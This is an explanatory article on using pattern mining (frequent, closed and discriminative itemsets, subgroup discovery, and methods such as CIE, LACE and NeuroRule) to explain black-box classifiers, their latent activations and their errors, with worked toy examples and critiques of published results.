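# Pattern mining for interpreting black-box models and their latent spaces

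## What are latent spaces and mined patterns?

Pattern mining is a branch of data analysis that searches tables for combinations of features that often occur together, or that occur much more often in one group of rows than in another. It began in the 1990s with the analysis of shop receipts, and researchers have since applied it to trained machine-learning models. It can describe which inputs lead to which predictions, which internal parts of a model are active together, and what the inputs that activate those parts have in common. A mined pattern is a short list of conditions joined by "and". Its main appeal is that a person can read it, unlike a model made up of millions or billions of numbers.

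### Classifiers, black boxes and units

Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI* (Pastor, 2021) describes a common design in which the model computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score.

A model is a black box when a person cannot follow how it turns an input into an output. The model may be hidden because a company offers it only through a web interface, or it may be open to inspection but contain too many numbers to follow. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) assumes a hidden model, so the analyst has only a list of inputs and matching outputs, which is less information than an open model provides. This assumption lets it treat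 human annotators and computer models in the same way. The paper names pattern mining as one way to analyse such a list, alongside statistical tests, simpler stand-in models and visualisation.

The black box is usually a neural network, a stack of layers that each transform the output of the layer before. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a paper on a tool for viewing image networks, describes the standard structure, in which an input layer receives the raw data, hidden layers compute new representations of it, and an output layer produces the label. The list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for one input is a latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's latent space. Each component of the vector is a unit (a neuron, in the simplest case), and its value for a given input is its activation. In image networks, the early layers typically pick up edges and changes of brightness,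 while later layers pick up more complex features that help detect objects.

For an image, a layer's output is a block of numbers made up of many channels. Each channel is a grid that holds the results of applying one filter across the image. An analyst may treat each channel as a unit.

### Why single units often reveal little

Researchers can try to interpret a latent vector one unit at a time, by collecting the inputs that activate each unit most and looking for what they share, but the results have often been confusing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers found a neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, that was highly active on images of lipstick and of wild boars. Another neuron in that layer was active on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. This is called polysemanticity,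 which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a strong response by one neuron to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In *NeuronScope* (2026), the pieces of text that activate one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B fall into several well-separated clusters of meaning.

A single unit can respond to several concepts partly because a network can represent the same concepts with different vectors. Suppose a layer has two units and represents two concepts. The vectors could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one unit for each concept. They could also be (1, 1) and (1, −1), in which case the first unit takes the same value for both concepts. The network's outputs stay the same if the next layer's weights undo the change. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* adds that the nonlinear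 functions between layers somewhat favour having one unit per concept, but some mixed neurons remain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also points to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so some units must represent several.

A single concept is also sometimes spread over many units. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) found that an image classifier's decisions did not depend on any single hidden neuron.

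Individual neurons can still be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in one type of language-model layer describe the model's features as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are extra networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. How much we can learn from a single neuron therefore varies with the model and the layer.

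Combinations of units can help identify what an image shows when single units are ambiguous. For example, if one unit is active on lipstick and wild boars, and another on wild boars and hedgehogs, an image that activates both probably shows a wild boar. The practical problem is choosing which sets of units to examine.

### From activations to a table of ones and zeros

Pattern mining needs a table in which each entry is either present or absent, but activations are real numbers, so they are usually converted with a threshold. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) uses networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Zero is then a natural threshold, so units with a positive activation get a 1 and the rest get a 0. The results for all inputs form the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column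 per unit.

This step discards information. Activations of 0.01 and 9 both become 1, although they may affect later layers very differently. Fischer and colleagues accept this loss to get clear statements about which units are on together. On/off states also matter mathematically in a ReLU network, as *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) explains. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear formula (plus a constant), which applies to all inputs that produce those states. But the number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially with the number of units, and a pattern that names two or three units fixes only a small part of a combination.

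Here is a toy activation matrix for a layer with four units, *a* to *d*, and a classifier with two labels.

| Input | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | negative |
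| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |

The last column holds the model's predictions, which may be wrong, so patterns mined from this table describe the model's behaviour and not the true state of the inputs.

### Itemsets, support and the Apriori search

The vocabulary comes from retail. Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, wanted to search sales records for rules of the kind "98% of customers who buy tyres and car accessories also have their car serviced". An item was a product and a row was one customer's purchase. In an activation matrix an item is an active unit and a row is one input. An itemset is any set of items, and a row contains the itemset if it contains all of its items. The support of an itemset *X* in a table of *N* rows is

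$$\text{supp}(X) = \frac{\text{number of rows that contain } X}{N}.$$

Unit *a* is active in eight of the ten rows, so {*a*} has support 0.8. The pair {*a*, *b*} occurs in rows 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so its support is 0.5. The triple {*a*, *b*, *c*} occurs only in rows 1 and 4, so its support is 0.2.

Adding an item to an itemset never increases its support. Every row that contains {*a*, *b*, *c*} also contains {*a*, *b*}, so the larger set cannot appear in more rows than the smaller one.

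This fact makes the search feasible. With *m* units there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 non-empty itemsets, and counting the support of each is impractical beyond a few dozen units. But an analyst who wants only frequent itemsets, those whose support reaches a chosen minimum, can skip every itemset that contains an infrequent one. Agrawal and Srikant's Apriori algorithm uses this rule to search level by level. On the toy table, with a minimum support of 0.3 (three rows), it works as follows.

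1. Count the single units. They occur in 8, 7, 4 and 4 rows, so all four are frequent.
2. Form all six pairs and count them. {*a*, *b*} occurs in five rows, and {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*} in three each. {*b*, *d*} occurs in only two and {*c*, *d*} in none, so these two drop out.
3. Join frequent pairs that share their first item, which gives {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*}. Before counting, delete any triple with an infrequent pair inside it. {*a*, *b*, *d*} goes because of {*b*, *d*}, and {*a*, *c*, *d*} goes because of {*c*, *d*}.
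4. Count the one survivor, {*a*, *b*, *c*}. It occurs in two rows, which is too few, and the search ends.

The algorithm counted eleven of the fifteen possible itemsets and found eight frequent ones. It skipped only four, but the number skipped grows quickly with the number of items. Earlier algorithms extended each frequent itemset with the other items in the row they were reading, so they counted many candidates that turned out to be rare. In Agrawal and Srikant's tests, Apriori and a close variant outperformed them by a factor of three on small problems and more than ten on large ones.

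### Pattern explosion and closed itemsets

Apriori saves work on infrequent itemsets, but it doesn't help when a huge number of itemsets are frequent. For example, suppose a table has two rows, one with units 1 to 50 active and the other with units 1 to 100 active. If an itemset counts as frequent when it occurs at least once, then every non-empty subset of the hundred units is frequent, which gives about 10<sup>30</sup> itemsets. This long-standing problem in the field is called pattern explosion. The method returns far more patterns than anyone can read, and most of them are redundant. Fischer and colleagues note that rule miners based on frequency or on statistical tests typically return millions of rules even for small datasets, which is too many to make a model understandable.

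Some of the repetition can be removed without losing information. *Discovering frequent closed itemsets for association rules* (Pasquier, Bastide and colleagues, 1999) keeps only the closed itemsets. An itemset is closed if adding any other item would lower its support. In the paper's example of a shop with five customers, three bought both B and C, and all three also bought E. So {B, C} is not closed, because {B, C, E} has the same support. An analyst can recover every other frequent itemset and its support from the frequent closed itemsets and their supports. In the two-row table above, only two of the 10<sup>30</sup> itemsets are closed.

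How much this shortens the list depends on the data. In the ten-row table, all eleven itemsets that occur are closed, so keeping only closed itemsets removes nothing. Pasquier and colleagues found that their algorithm ran about as fast as Apriori on weakly correlated data and clearly faster on strongly correlated data such as census records. Noise can also keep the list long. If a fourth customer bought B and C but not E, {B, C} would be closed again and both itemsets would stay on the list. Activations are noisy, and Fischer and colleagues look for one small set of rules that together compress the table well, following the minimum description length (MDL) principle, rather than keeping every pattern above a threshold.

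### Frequent patterns and discriminative patterns

The prediction column has played no part so far. Bringing it in takes a rule *X* → *Y*, where *X* is an itemset and *Y* is, in this case, the label "positive". The confidence of the rule is the share of rows with *X* that also have *Y*:

$$\text{conf}(X \to Y) = \frac{\text{supp}(X \cup Y)}{\text{supp}(X)}.$$

Of the five rows with {*a*, *b*}, four have a positive prediction, so the confidence is 0.8. Whether that is impressive depends on how common positive predictions are anyway. Lift makes the comparison by division:

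$$\text{lift}(X \to Y) = \frac{\text{conf}(X \to Y)}{\text{supp}(Y)}.$$

Half of the ten predictions are positive, so {*a*, *b*} has a lift of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A lift of 1 would mean no association.

Lift ignores how many rows a pattern covers. {*a*, *b*, *d*} occurs once, in a row with a positive prediction, and gets the maximum lift of 2 on the strength of that single row. Weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc) takes size into account:

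$$\text{WRAcc}(X \to Y) = \text{supp}(X) \cdot \big(\text{conf}(X \to Y) - \text{supp}(Y)\big).$$

WRAcc multiplied by the number of rows is how many more positive predictions the pattern covers than it would if it were independent of the label.

| Itemset | Support | Confidence | Lift | WRAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| {*b*} | 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.05 |
| {*c*} | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
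| {*d*} | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 0.2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| {*a*, *b*, *d*} | 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.05 |

A search for frequent patterns ranks {*a*} first, but unit *a* is active on three of the five negative inputs as well as all five positive ones, so its WRAcc is only 0.10. A unit that is active on every input has a support of 1 but a WRAcc of exactly 0, because it does not separate the classes at all. Two pairs have the highest WRAcc. {*a*, *b*} covers four positive predictions where 2.5 would be expected, and {*a*, *c*} covers three where 1.5 would be expected. Both have a surplus of 1.5 rows out of ten, which gives a WRAcc of 0.15. These are discriminative patterns, which are markedly more common in one class than in the other. Frequency is a poor guide to them. With the minimum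 support at 0.4, Apriori would have discarded {*a*, *c*} even though all of its predictions are positive.

Which of the two pairs is better depends on whether the analyst wants a broad pattern with an exception or a narrow one without. *Subgroup Discovery* (Atzmueller, 2015) reviews the search for describable subsets of data in which some target behaves unusually, a task closely related to mining discriminative patterns. Many of its quality measures multiply the gap between the target rate inside the pattern and the overall rate by the number of rows covered raised to a power between 0 and 1. The analyst can express the preference by choosing the power. A power of 1 ranks patterns as WRAcc does, and a power of 0 ranks them as lift does. With a power of one half, {*a*, *c*} scores 0.87, {*a*, *b*, *c*} scores 0.71 despite covering only two rows, and {*a*, *b*} scores 0.67. A list of top patterns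 therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as the model.

Unlike support, WRAcc can also rise when items are added to an itemset. It rises from 0.10 for {*a*} to 0.15 for {*a*, *b*}, so a search can't rule out larger itemsets just because a smaller one scores low. Subgroup miners instead use what Atzmueller calls optimistic estimates, which are upper limits on the score that any extension of a pattern could reach. For example, unit *d* occurs in one row with a positive prediction. An extension of {*d*} could at best keep that row and exclude all the negative ones, for a WRAcc of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Two patterns with a WRAcc of 0.15 have already been found, so a search for the best two can skip every itemset that contains *d*.

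### Where to mine

The same arithmetic works on any table of present and absent items, and a model offers more than one such table.

The easiest kind of pattern to get has features of the input as its items and the model's prediction as its label. One of Pastor's examples, from a dataset of criminal defendants, links an age of 25 to 45 and eight prior offences to a prediction that the person will reoffend. Finding such patterns requires no access to the model's interior, but the features must mean something to a reader. As Blandfort and colleagues point out, a correlation between the colour of one pixel and the label "dog" is hard to make sense of and may well be a statistical accident.

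An analyst can also mine activations, as in the ten rows above. This requires access to the hidden layers, but it gives patterns closer to the model's own workings, either within one layer or across several. However, the items have no meaningful names, so an analyst can find that {*a*, *c*} goes with positive predictions without knowing what those two columns stand for.

To find out, the analyst can go back to the inputs on which the pattern is active, which for {*a*, *c*} are inputs 1, 4 and 5. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* does a simple version of this for single neurons, averaging all the training images that activate a neuron and inspecting the result. For a set of units, the analyst can mine again, this time for familiar features that are common among inputs 1, 4 and 5 and rare among the other seven. If those three inputs were photographs of striped animals and no other input had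 stripes, "striped" would be a second description of the same three rows, known as a redescription.

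## How can patterns in inputs and predictions explain a classifier?

A pattern that links feature values to a predicted label describes only part of a classifier's behaviour. The difficulty is choosing a few patterns that together describe it well.

### Decision sets

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) approximates a black box with a two-level decision set, a set of if-then rules nested inside broader conditions. The outer condition defines a region of the data, such as loan applicants under 30. The inner rules give the model's label for cases in that region, for example "if income is low and there is an earlier default, refuse". Each rule is a triple (*q*, *s*, *c*) of an outer condition, an inner condition and a label.

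A frequent itemset miner supplies the candidate conditions, and an optimiser picks a combination of them. The optimiser needs a measure of fidelity, and Lakkaraju and colleagues used its opposite, disagreement. For each rule in a decision set *R*, they counted the rows that satisfy both conditions but that the black box *B* labels differently, and they added up the counts:

$$\text{disagreement}(R) = \sum_{(q,s,c) \in R} \big|\{x : x \text{ satisfies } q \wedge s \text{ and } B(x) \neq c\}\big|.$$

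They measured interpretability partly by the number of rules, with fewer being better. Rule count and disagreement with the model can't be enough alone, since an empty decision set has no rules and never disagrees with anything. A later version called MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) uses seven interpretability measures, according to *How do I fool you?* (2019), which builds on MUSE to construct explanations that deliberately mislead users. Many different rule sets can match the same model about equally well, so someone who wants to hide a feature's role may be able to choose a set that hides it.

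MUSE finds its candidate conditions with Apriori, so its optimiser cannot use a condition that is rare in the whole dataset, however well it separates the classes. Moradi and Samwald (2020) make this their main objection in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*. They think the problem is worst for text, where the most frequent words, such as "the" and "is", turn up in every class. They also object that decision sets try to avoid overlapping rules, although an overlap may show the user where the model is uncertain.

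### Confident Itemsets Explanation

Moradi and Samwald's alternative, Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE), selects itemsets by their association with a predicted class rather than by their frequency.

1. Turn each row into items. In a table, an item is a feature, an operator and a value, such as "hours per week in 46–60". The user chooses the ranges for numeric features. In a text, every word is an item.
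2. Run the black box on all rows and group them by predicted class. Moradi and Samwald call each group a subspace.
3. For each class, compute the confidence of every single item that occurs in its group. Keep the items that reach a minimum confidence.
4. Join kept itemsets of the same size that differ in only one item. Keep the larger itemset if it reaches the minimum and every subset of it does too.
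5. Repeat step 4 with larger itemsets until nothing new qualifies or the itemsets reach a maximum size.

Moradi and Samwald define the confidence of an itemset *I* in a class *C* as

$$\text{Confidence}(I, C) = \frac{P(I \mid C)}{P(I)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this equals *P*(*C* | *I*) / *P*(*C*), which is lift. But the values they report don't fit this formula. For a classifier that sorts questions by topic, they give the word "magnesium" a confidence of 1.0 for the class "substance". A lift of 1.0 would mean no association. None of the values in their examples is above 1.0, although any itemset more common in a class than elsewhere has a lift above 1. The values look like ordinary confidence, *P*(*C* | *I*), in which case 1.0 means that the classifier put every question containing "magnesium" in the class "substance".

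The thresholds are also more consistent with ordinary confidence than with lift. The analyst sets the minimum, and the worked examples use 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A minimum lift of 0.7 would make little sense, because it would admit items that are rarer in the class than in the data as a whole.

Many of the words in the "substance" list are infrequent. "Saliva", "charcoal" and "magnesium" each occur in about 3% of the questions the classifier put in the class, so a search for frequent words would probably miss them.

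### From itemsets to explanations

To explain one prediction, CIE collects all the confident itemsets that occur in the row and adds up their confidence values for each class. The class with the highest total is CIE's prediction of the model's label. For the question "Where is Mile High Stadium?", the itemsets for the class "other location" are "where" (0.888), "stadium" (0.666) and the two words together (1.0), which total about 2.555. The only itemset for another class is "mile", with a confidence of 0.666 for "count". The classifier also chose "other location". The total is a score rather than a probability, because the pair contains both single words and so the sum counts the same evidence more than once.

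The itemsets can also suggest why a model made a mistake. For the question of which singer's theme song was "When the Moon Comes over the Mountain", the classifier predicted the class "mountain" instead of a person. CIE found the word "mountain" with a confidence of 0.666 for that class, and "when" with 0.661 for "date". This is only a hint, because a high confidence shows that the word and the label occur together in the data, not that the word caused this prediction.

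A class may have too many confident itemsets to read, so to explain the whole class, CIE searches for a subset that maximises a weighted sum of six rewards. One reward is for fidelity, which here means the share of rows in the predicted class whose label the explanation reproduces. Another is for coverage, the number of those rows that contain at least one chosen itemset. The other four favour fewer itemsets, fewer items in total, a lower maximum itemset length and fewer pairs of itemsets that share an item. Cross-validation sets the weights, and the user sets limits on size.

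### How well CIE matched the models

Moradi and Samwald tested CIE on three tables and three collections of text. The tables were Adult (census records, with income above or below $50,000 as the label), Compas (defendants' risk of reoffending) and a thyroid disease dataset. The texts were TREC questions in 50 classes, phrases from film reviews in five sentiment classes, and phone messages labelled as spam or not spam. They trained a neural network, a support vector machine and boosted decision trees on each table, and an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, on each text collection.

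They compared CIE with their own implementation of MUSE and with LIME, which randomly alters an input, measures how the model's output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. They also compared it with two simpler baselines, one using the most important features of each class and the other using random features. The table shows fidelity for individual predictions, which is the agreement between the explanation's label and the model's. The figures for the first three datasets are for the neural network.

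| Method | Adult | Compas | Thyroid | TREC questions | Film reviews | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.822 | 0.896 | 0.859 | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| MUSE | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.754 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| Most important features | 0.767 | 0.759 | 0.740 | 0.744 | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| Random features | 0.561 | 0.530 | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.489 |

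MUSE beat LIME on Adult and Compas but did poorly on text, where it was only about 0.01 better than taking the most important words. For explanations of whole classes, it was no better than that baseline on any text collection. This supports the objection to frequent itemsets, although Moradi and Samwald had to adapt MUSE to text themselves. LIME did best on the thyroid data for two of the three models. Moradi and Samwald suggest this is because the dataset has more continuous features, which CIE must cut into ranges.

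A useful baseline is missing, namely an "explanation" that always answers "not spam". Most messages in a spam collection are ordinary, so this baseline could agree with the classifier quite often while explaining nothing.

CIE also needed fewer patterns. To reach 76% fidelity on the TREC questions, it used 40 itemsets, compared with 70 weighted features for LIME and 80 itemsets for MUSE. Moradi and Samwald treat smaller explanations as more interpretable, but they also had people rate the explanations. Twenty researchers and postgraduates in AI or related fields each saw 18 cases with the model's prediction, the true class and an explanation. They scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on ease of understanding, ease of inferring the model's logic, size and relevance.

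| Cases | CIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.24 |
| Tables | 3.49 | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| All | 3.41 | 2.83 | 1.74 |

Participants commented that they liked having a confidence value beside each pattern and seeing features in combination. But these scores are opinions, and the study did not test whether participants could predict the model's output for a new case. The participants also knew far more about machine learning than most people who receive an automated decision.

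### What CIE misses: the exclusive-or problem

CIE requires every subset of an itemset to be confident too, which resembles the rule behind Apriori. Apriori's rule never loses a frequent itemset, but confidence and lift can both rise when an item is added, so CIE may discard good patterns.

An exclusive-or classifier shows the problem most clearly. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and predicts "positive" when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the four input combinations are equally common, so half of the predictions are positive.

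| Itemset | Support | Confidence for "positive" | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*x* = 1} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {*y* = 0} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {*x* = 1, *y* = 0} | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| {*x* = 1, *y* = 1} | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Neither *x* nor *y* alone gives any information about the prediction, but together they determine it. If CIE uses lift, as its formula implies, any threshold above 1 removes all the single items. The search then has no items to combine, so it never considers the pair with lift 2 and returns no explanation. A threshold of 1 or less would keep the pair, but also every item that has no association with the class.

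The same thing happens with ordinary confidence. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 exclude the pair because the single items only reach 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the pair, but also keeps four uninformative single items.

Less extreme cases can have the same problem. In the stadium example, the pair "where" and "stadium" has a confidence of 1.0, but "stadium" alone has 0.666. At a threshold of 0.7, which Moradi and Samwald use in another example, CIE would drop "stadium" and therefore the pair. Perfect exclusive-or behaviour is probably rare in real data, and fidelity of around 0.9 suggests that single items or their combinations usually carried enough information in these six datasets. But a user who gets an empty or weak explanation can't tell whether the model ignores those features or uses them only in combination.

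### LACE: rules around one prediction

LACE (Local Agnostic attribute Contribution Explanation), a method in Pastor's thesis, looks for combinations of attribute values near the case being explained. It takes the *K* training rows most similar to that case, labels them with the black box, and trains a rule-based classifier on the labelled rows. By default, a rule must cover at least 1% of these neighbours with at least 50% confidence. LACE keeps the rules whose conditions the case satisfies. The conditions in a rule don't have to be predictive individually.

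It then measures how much each rule matters to the model. For a set of features *S*, it computes the prediction difference

$$\delta_S = f(c \mid x) - F(c \mid x_{A \setminus S}),$$

where *f* is the model's probability for class *c*, *A* is the set of all features and *F* is the average probability when values from the data replace those in *S*. LACE does this only for each single feature, each rule and the union of all the rules, which avoids checking every possible combination. This step needs more than predicted labels, because the model must return probabilities for altered inputs. Some of these inputs may be unrealistic, even though the neighbours are real rows.

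The rules are unreliable if the neighbourhood has too few rows, and no longer local if it has too many. LACE compares the effect of removing the union of the rules with the effect of removing every feature. If the two differ by less than 0.02, the rules account for nearly all of the effect, and LACE stops. Otherwise it enlarges the neighbourhood until the difference starts to grow or *K* becomes too large.

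Pastor illustrates the method with monk-1, an artificial dataset whose label is 1 if *a* = *b* or *e* = 1. The relationship between *a* and *b* makes the problem much like exclusive-or. Features *a* and *b* have three possible values each and *e* has four, so label 1 applies to half of the rows in the full dataset and half of the rows with *a* = 3. The item *a* = 3 therefore has a lift of 1, but {*a* = 3, *b* = 3} has a lift of 2.

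For a row with *a* = 3, *b* = 3 and *e* = 1, LACE found both {*a* = 3, *b* = 3} and {*e* = 1} as reasons for a neural network's prediction of 1. Removing *a* and *b* had almost no effect on the prediction because *e* = 1 was still enough, while removing all three changed it a lot. LIME gave nearly all the weight to *e*. SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the features, gave some credit to *a* and *b* but could not show that they acted together. Anchor looks for a single rule that is enough to fix the prediction, so it correctly returned {*e* = 1} but left out {*a* = 3, *b* = 3}.

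When Pastor replaced the network with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent, LACE returned only {*e* = 1}. The prediction was the same, but this model had not learned the *a* = *b* rule, so the explanation omitted the rule even though it was present in the data.

To compare LACE with Anchor on real data, Pastor planted rules in the Compas dataset by changing the label of every training row that matched a random combination of two or three feature values. Over 20 combinations, LACE recovered the exact rule in 85.7% of explanations on average, compared with 77.35% for Anchor. Pastor also used both methods to explain decision trees, whose true rules are visible. LACE found the exact path for 39.4% of predictions on average, and Anchor for 27%. Both did worse on deeper trees. LACE fell from 65% at depth 2 to 16% at depth 6, mostly because it returned only part of the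 path. LACE can return several rules while Anchor returns one, so LACE has more chances to match the true rule.

### Finding groups in which a feature matters

LIME and SHAP give each feature a number, its attribution, for each prediction. Thousands of these numbers are hard to read, and averaging them can hide differences between groups. Ma (2019), in *Explain Variable Influence in Black-box Models through Pattern Mining*, proposed describing groups of rows instead. The analyst chooses one feature and computes its attribution in every row. Subgroup discovery then uses this attribution as its target, instead of the predicted label, and finds groups in which the attribution is unusually high or low.

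Ma scores a pattern *P* by comparing its mean attribution μ<sub>*P*</sub> with that of every more general pattern *H*, including the whole dataset:

$$q(P) = n_P^{\,a} \cdot \Big(\mu_P - \max_{H \subset P} \mu_H\Big).$$

Here *n*<sub>*P*</sub> is the size of the group and *a* is usually 0.5. Comparing each pattern with more general ones removes repetition. If the mean is 0.50 overall, 0.78 for people over 40 and 0.80 for men over 40, adding "men" raises the mean by only 0.02, so the longer pattern scores low. Without this comparison, the top four patterns in one of Ma's experiments all contained "husband".

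To test whether the method could find a known answer, Ma added a random 0/1 column and ten columns of noise to a credit dataset. The model gave sex a weight of 0.8 when the 0/1 column was 1 and 0.1 when it was 0. The search for groups in which sex had unusual influence ranked the 0/1 column first, with a score of 0.024. The next pattern scored 0.009.

Ma used KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values, to study how sex influenced a neural network's income predictions on the Adult data. The mean attribution was near zero overall (−0.0001) because it averaged over opposite effects, including means of +0.020 for husbands and −0.039 for married women recorded as wives. This doesn't show that marriage changes how the network uses sex, because SHAP measures the effect of a row's actual value, and nearly all husbands are men. The pattern "husband" may therefore score high just because it selects men.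 Comparing married men with unmarried men would be more informative.

The patterns can use information that the model never received. Ma trained a classifier to predict the gender of Amazon reviewers from the words in their reviews, then searched for patterns in the product categories. The word "husband" pushed predictions towards "female" with an average attribution of 0.0765. The average was 0.1416 in reviews of dietary supplements and 0.0663 in reviews of books.

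The attribution method can change the findings completely. Ma compared the ranked lists of subgroups obtained from LIME and KernelSHAP, using a similarity score that runs from 0 for entirely different lists to 1 for identical ones. The score was about 0.9 for sex but 0 for race, and Ma could not tell which list was closer to the truth. These subgroups describe the attributions, so they can be no more reliable than the attributions are.

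Subgroup discovery can also explain models that aren't classifiers. *Methods for explaining Top-N recommendations through subgroup discovery* applies it to two recommender models on four datasets to find which items or sequences of items in a user's history the models use.

### Evolving rules instead of mining them

A search can also find rules without listing candidate itemsets. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with a population of 100 rule sets and repeatedly combines and randomly changes them over 200 generations. The rule sets that agree most often with a neural network's predictions are more likely to survive. A second objective can favour rule sets with fewer conditions.

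This gives up the completeness of mining, which finds every pattern that meets its thresholds, but allows richer conditions. A NeuroRule condition can compare two features. In monk-1, "*a* ≥ *b* and *a* ≤ *b*" would express *a* = *b* in one rule, while itemsets need a separate rule for each of the three values. The search also scores whole rule sets, so no condition has to be predictive alone.

Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets, using a small network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They trained the network on the rows with typical values and held back those with extreme values. The table shows results averaged over ten runs, with typical rows making up 80% of the data. The accuracy figures are for rule sets evolved with both objectives, and the last column shows how the second objective changed their size.

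| Dataset | Typical rows: network / rules | Extreme rows: network / rules | Conditions: one objective / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.000 / 0.947 | 0.759 / 0.925 | 38.6 / 1.5 |
| Heart disease | 0.888 / 0.893 | 0.777 / 0.848 | 132.4 / 7.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.749 / 0.724 | 0.692 / 0.698 | 102.9 / 5.8 |

The large reduction in size lowered accuracy only slightly. But these figures measure how often the network and the rules each gave the correct diagnosis, whereas fidelity in CIE means how often they agreed with each other. We can work out the agreement in one case. The network was right on all the typical breast cancer rows, so the rules agreed with it whenever they were right, which was on 94.7% of those rows. On the extreme rows, the rules were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%, so they disagreed on at least 16.6% of cases.

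Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' better accuracy on extreme rows as a strength, which it is if a hospital wants to replace the network with the rules. But the rules fail to explain the network in the cases where it makes most of its mistakes.

Learning from the network helped modestly. Rules that imitated the network beat rules evolved directly from the true diagnoses in seven of nine comparisons on typical rows when accuracy was the only objective, but in only four of nine when the second objective was included.

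The last experiment assumed that the original patient data were no longer available. Kodavanti and colleagues drew random values within each feature's range, used the network to label them, and evolved rules from those labels. Accuracy on typical rows fell in all nine comparisons, for example from 0.899 to 0.824 on breast cancer when typical rows made up 95% of the data. Random values produce many combinations that no patient has, and the network was not trained to label those sensibly. The rules then use some of their few conditions to imitate the network's labels for these combinations.

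## How do patterns show where a classifier fails?

Rules that imitate a classifier describe both its correct predictions and its mistakes. To describe only the mistakes, an analyst replaces the predicted class in the table's last column with whether the prediction was right or wrong. Discriminative patterns are then combinations of features that are much more common among errors than among correct predictions. A lift of 2 means that the model is wrong twice as often on rows with the pattern as it is overall.

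Searching for error patterns requires a ground-truth label for every row, whereas explaining predictions does not. These labels can be wrong, so an error pattern sometimes points to a problem in the data rather than in the model.

### Words that go with wrong answers

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer et al., 2022) searches for such patterns in text. Each row is a question or sentence, and each item is a word in it. In the paper's toy example, a model answers five questions about pictures of birds. The word "ducks" is frequent but occurs equally often in questions the model gets right and wrong. "How" and "many" occur together only in questions it gets wrong, which suggests it has trouble counting.

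The PREMISE algorithm allows alternatives inside a pattern. One of its patterns requires "what" together with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour", which would take three separate patterns with ordinary itemsets. PREMISE considers only alternatives with related meanings, which it finds using word vectors trained separately from the classifier.

To choose among patterns, PREMISE applies the MDL principle and looks for the set that lets it write down the table in the fewest bits. Imagine sending the table to someone who already knows which rows are errors. If a pattern occurs in *n*<sub>−</sub> of the *N*<sub>−</sub> wrong rows and *n*<sub>+</sub> of the *N*<sub>+</sub> right ones, specifying where it occurs takes

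$$\log_2 \binom{N_-}{n_-} + \log_2 \binom{N_+}{n_+} \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 rows are errors and a word occurs in 100 rows. Specifying which rows contain the word takes about 464 bits without the right/wrong column. If 90 of those 100 rows are errors, specifying them separately for each class takes about 403 bits, or 61 fewer. If the word is evenly split between the classes, this saves only about 4 bits, which is less than it takes to add the pattern to the set. A redundant pattern also saves too little to justify adding it, because an earlier pattern has already saved those bits.

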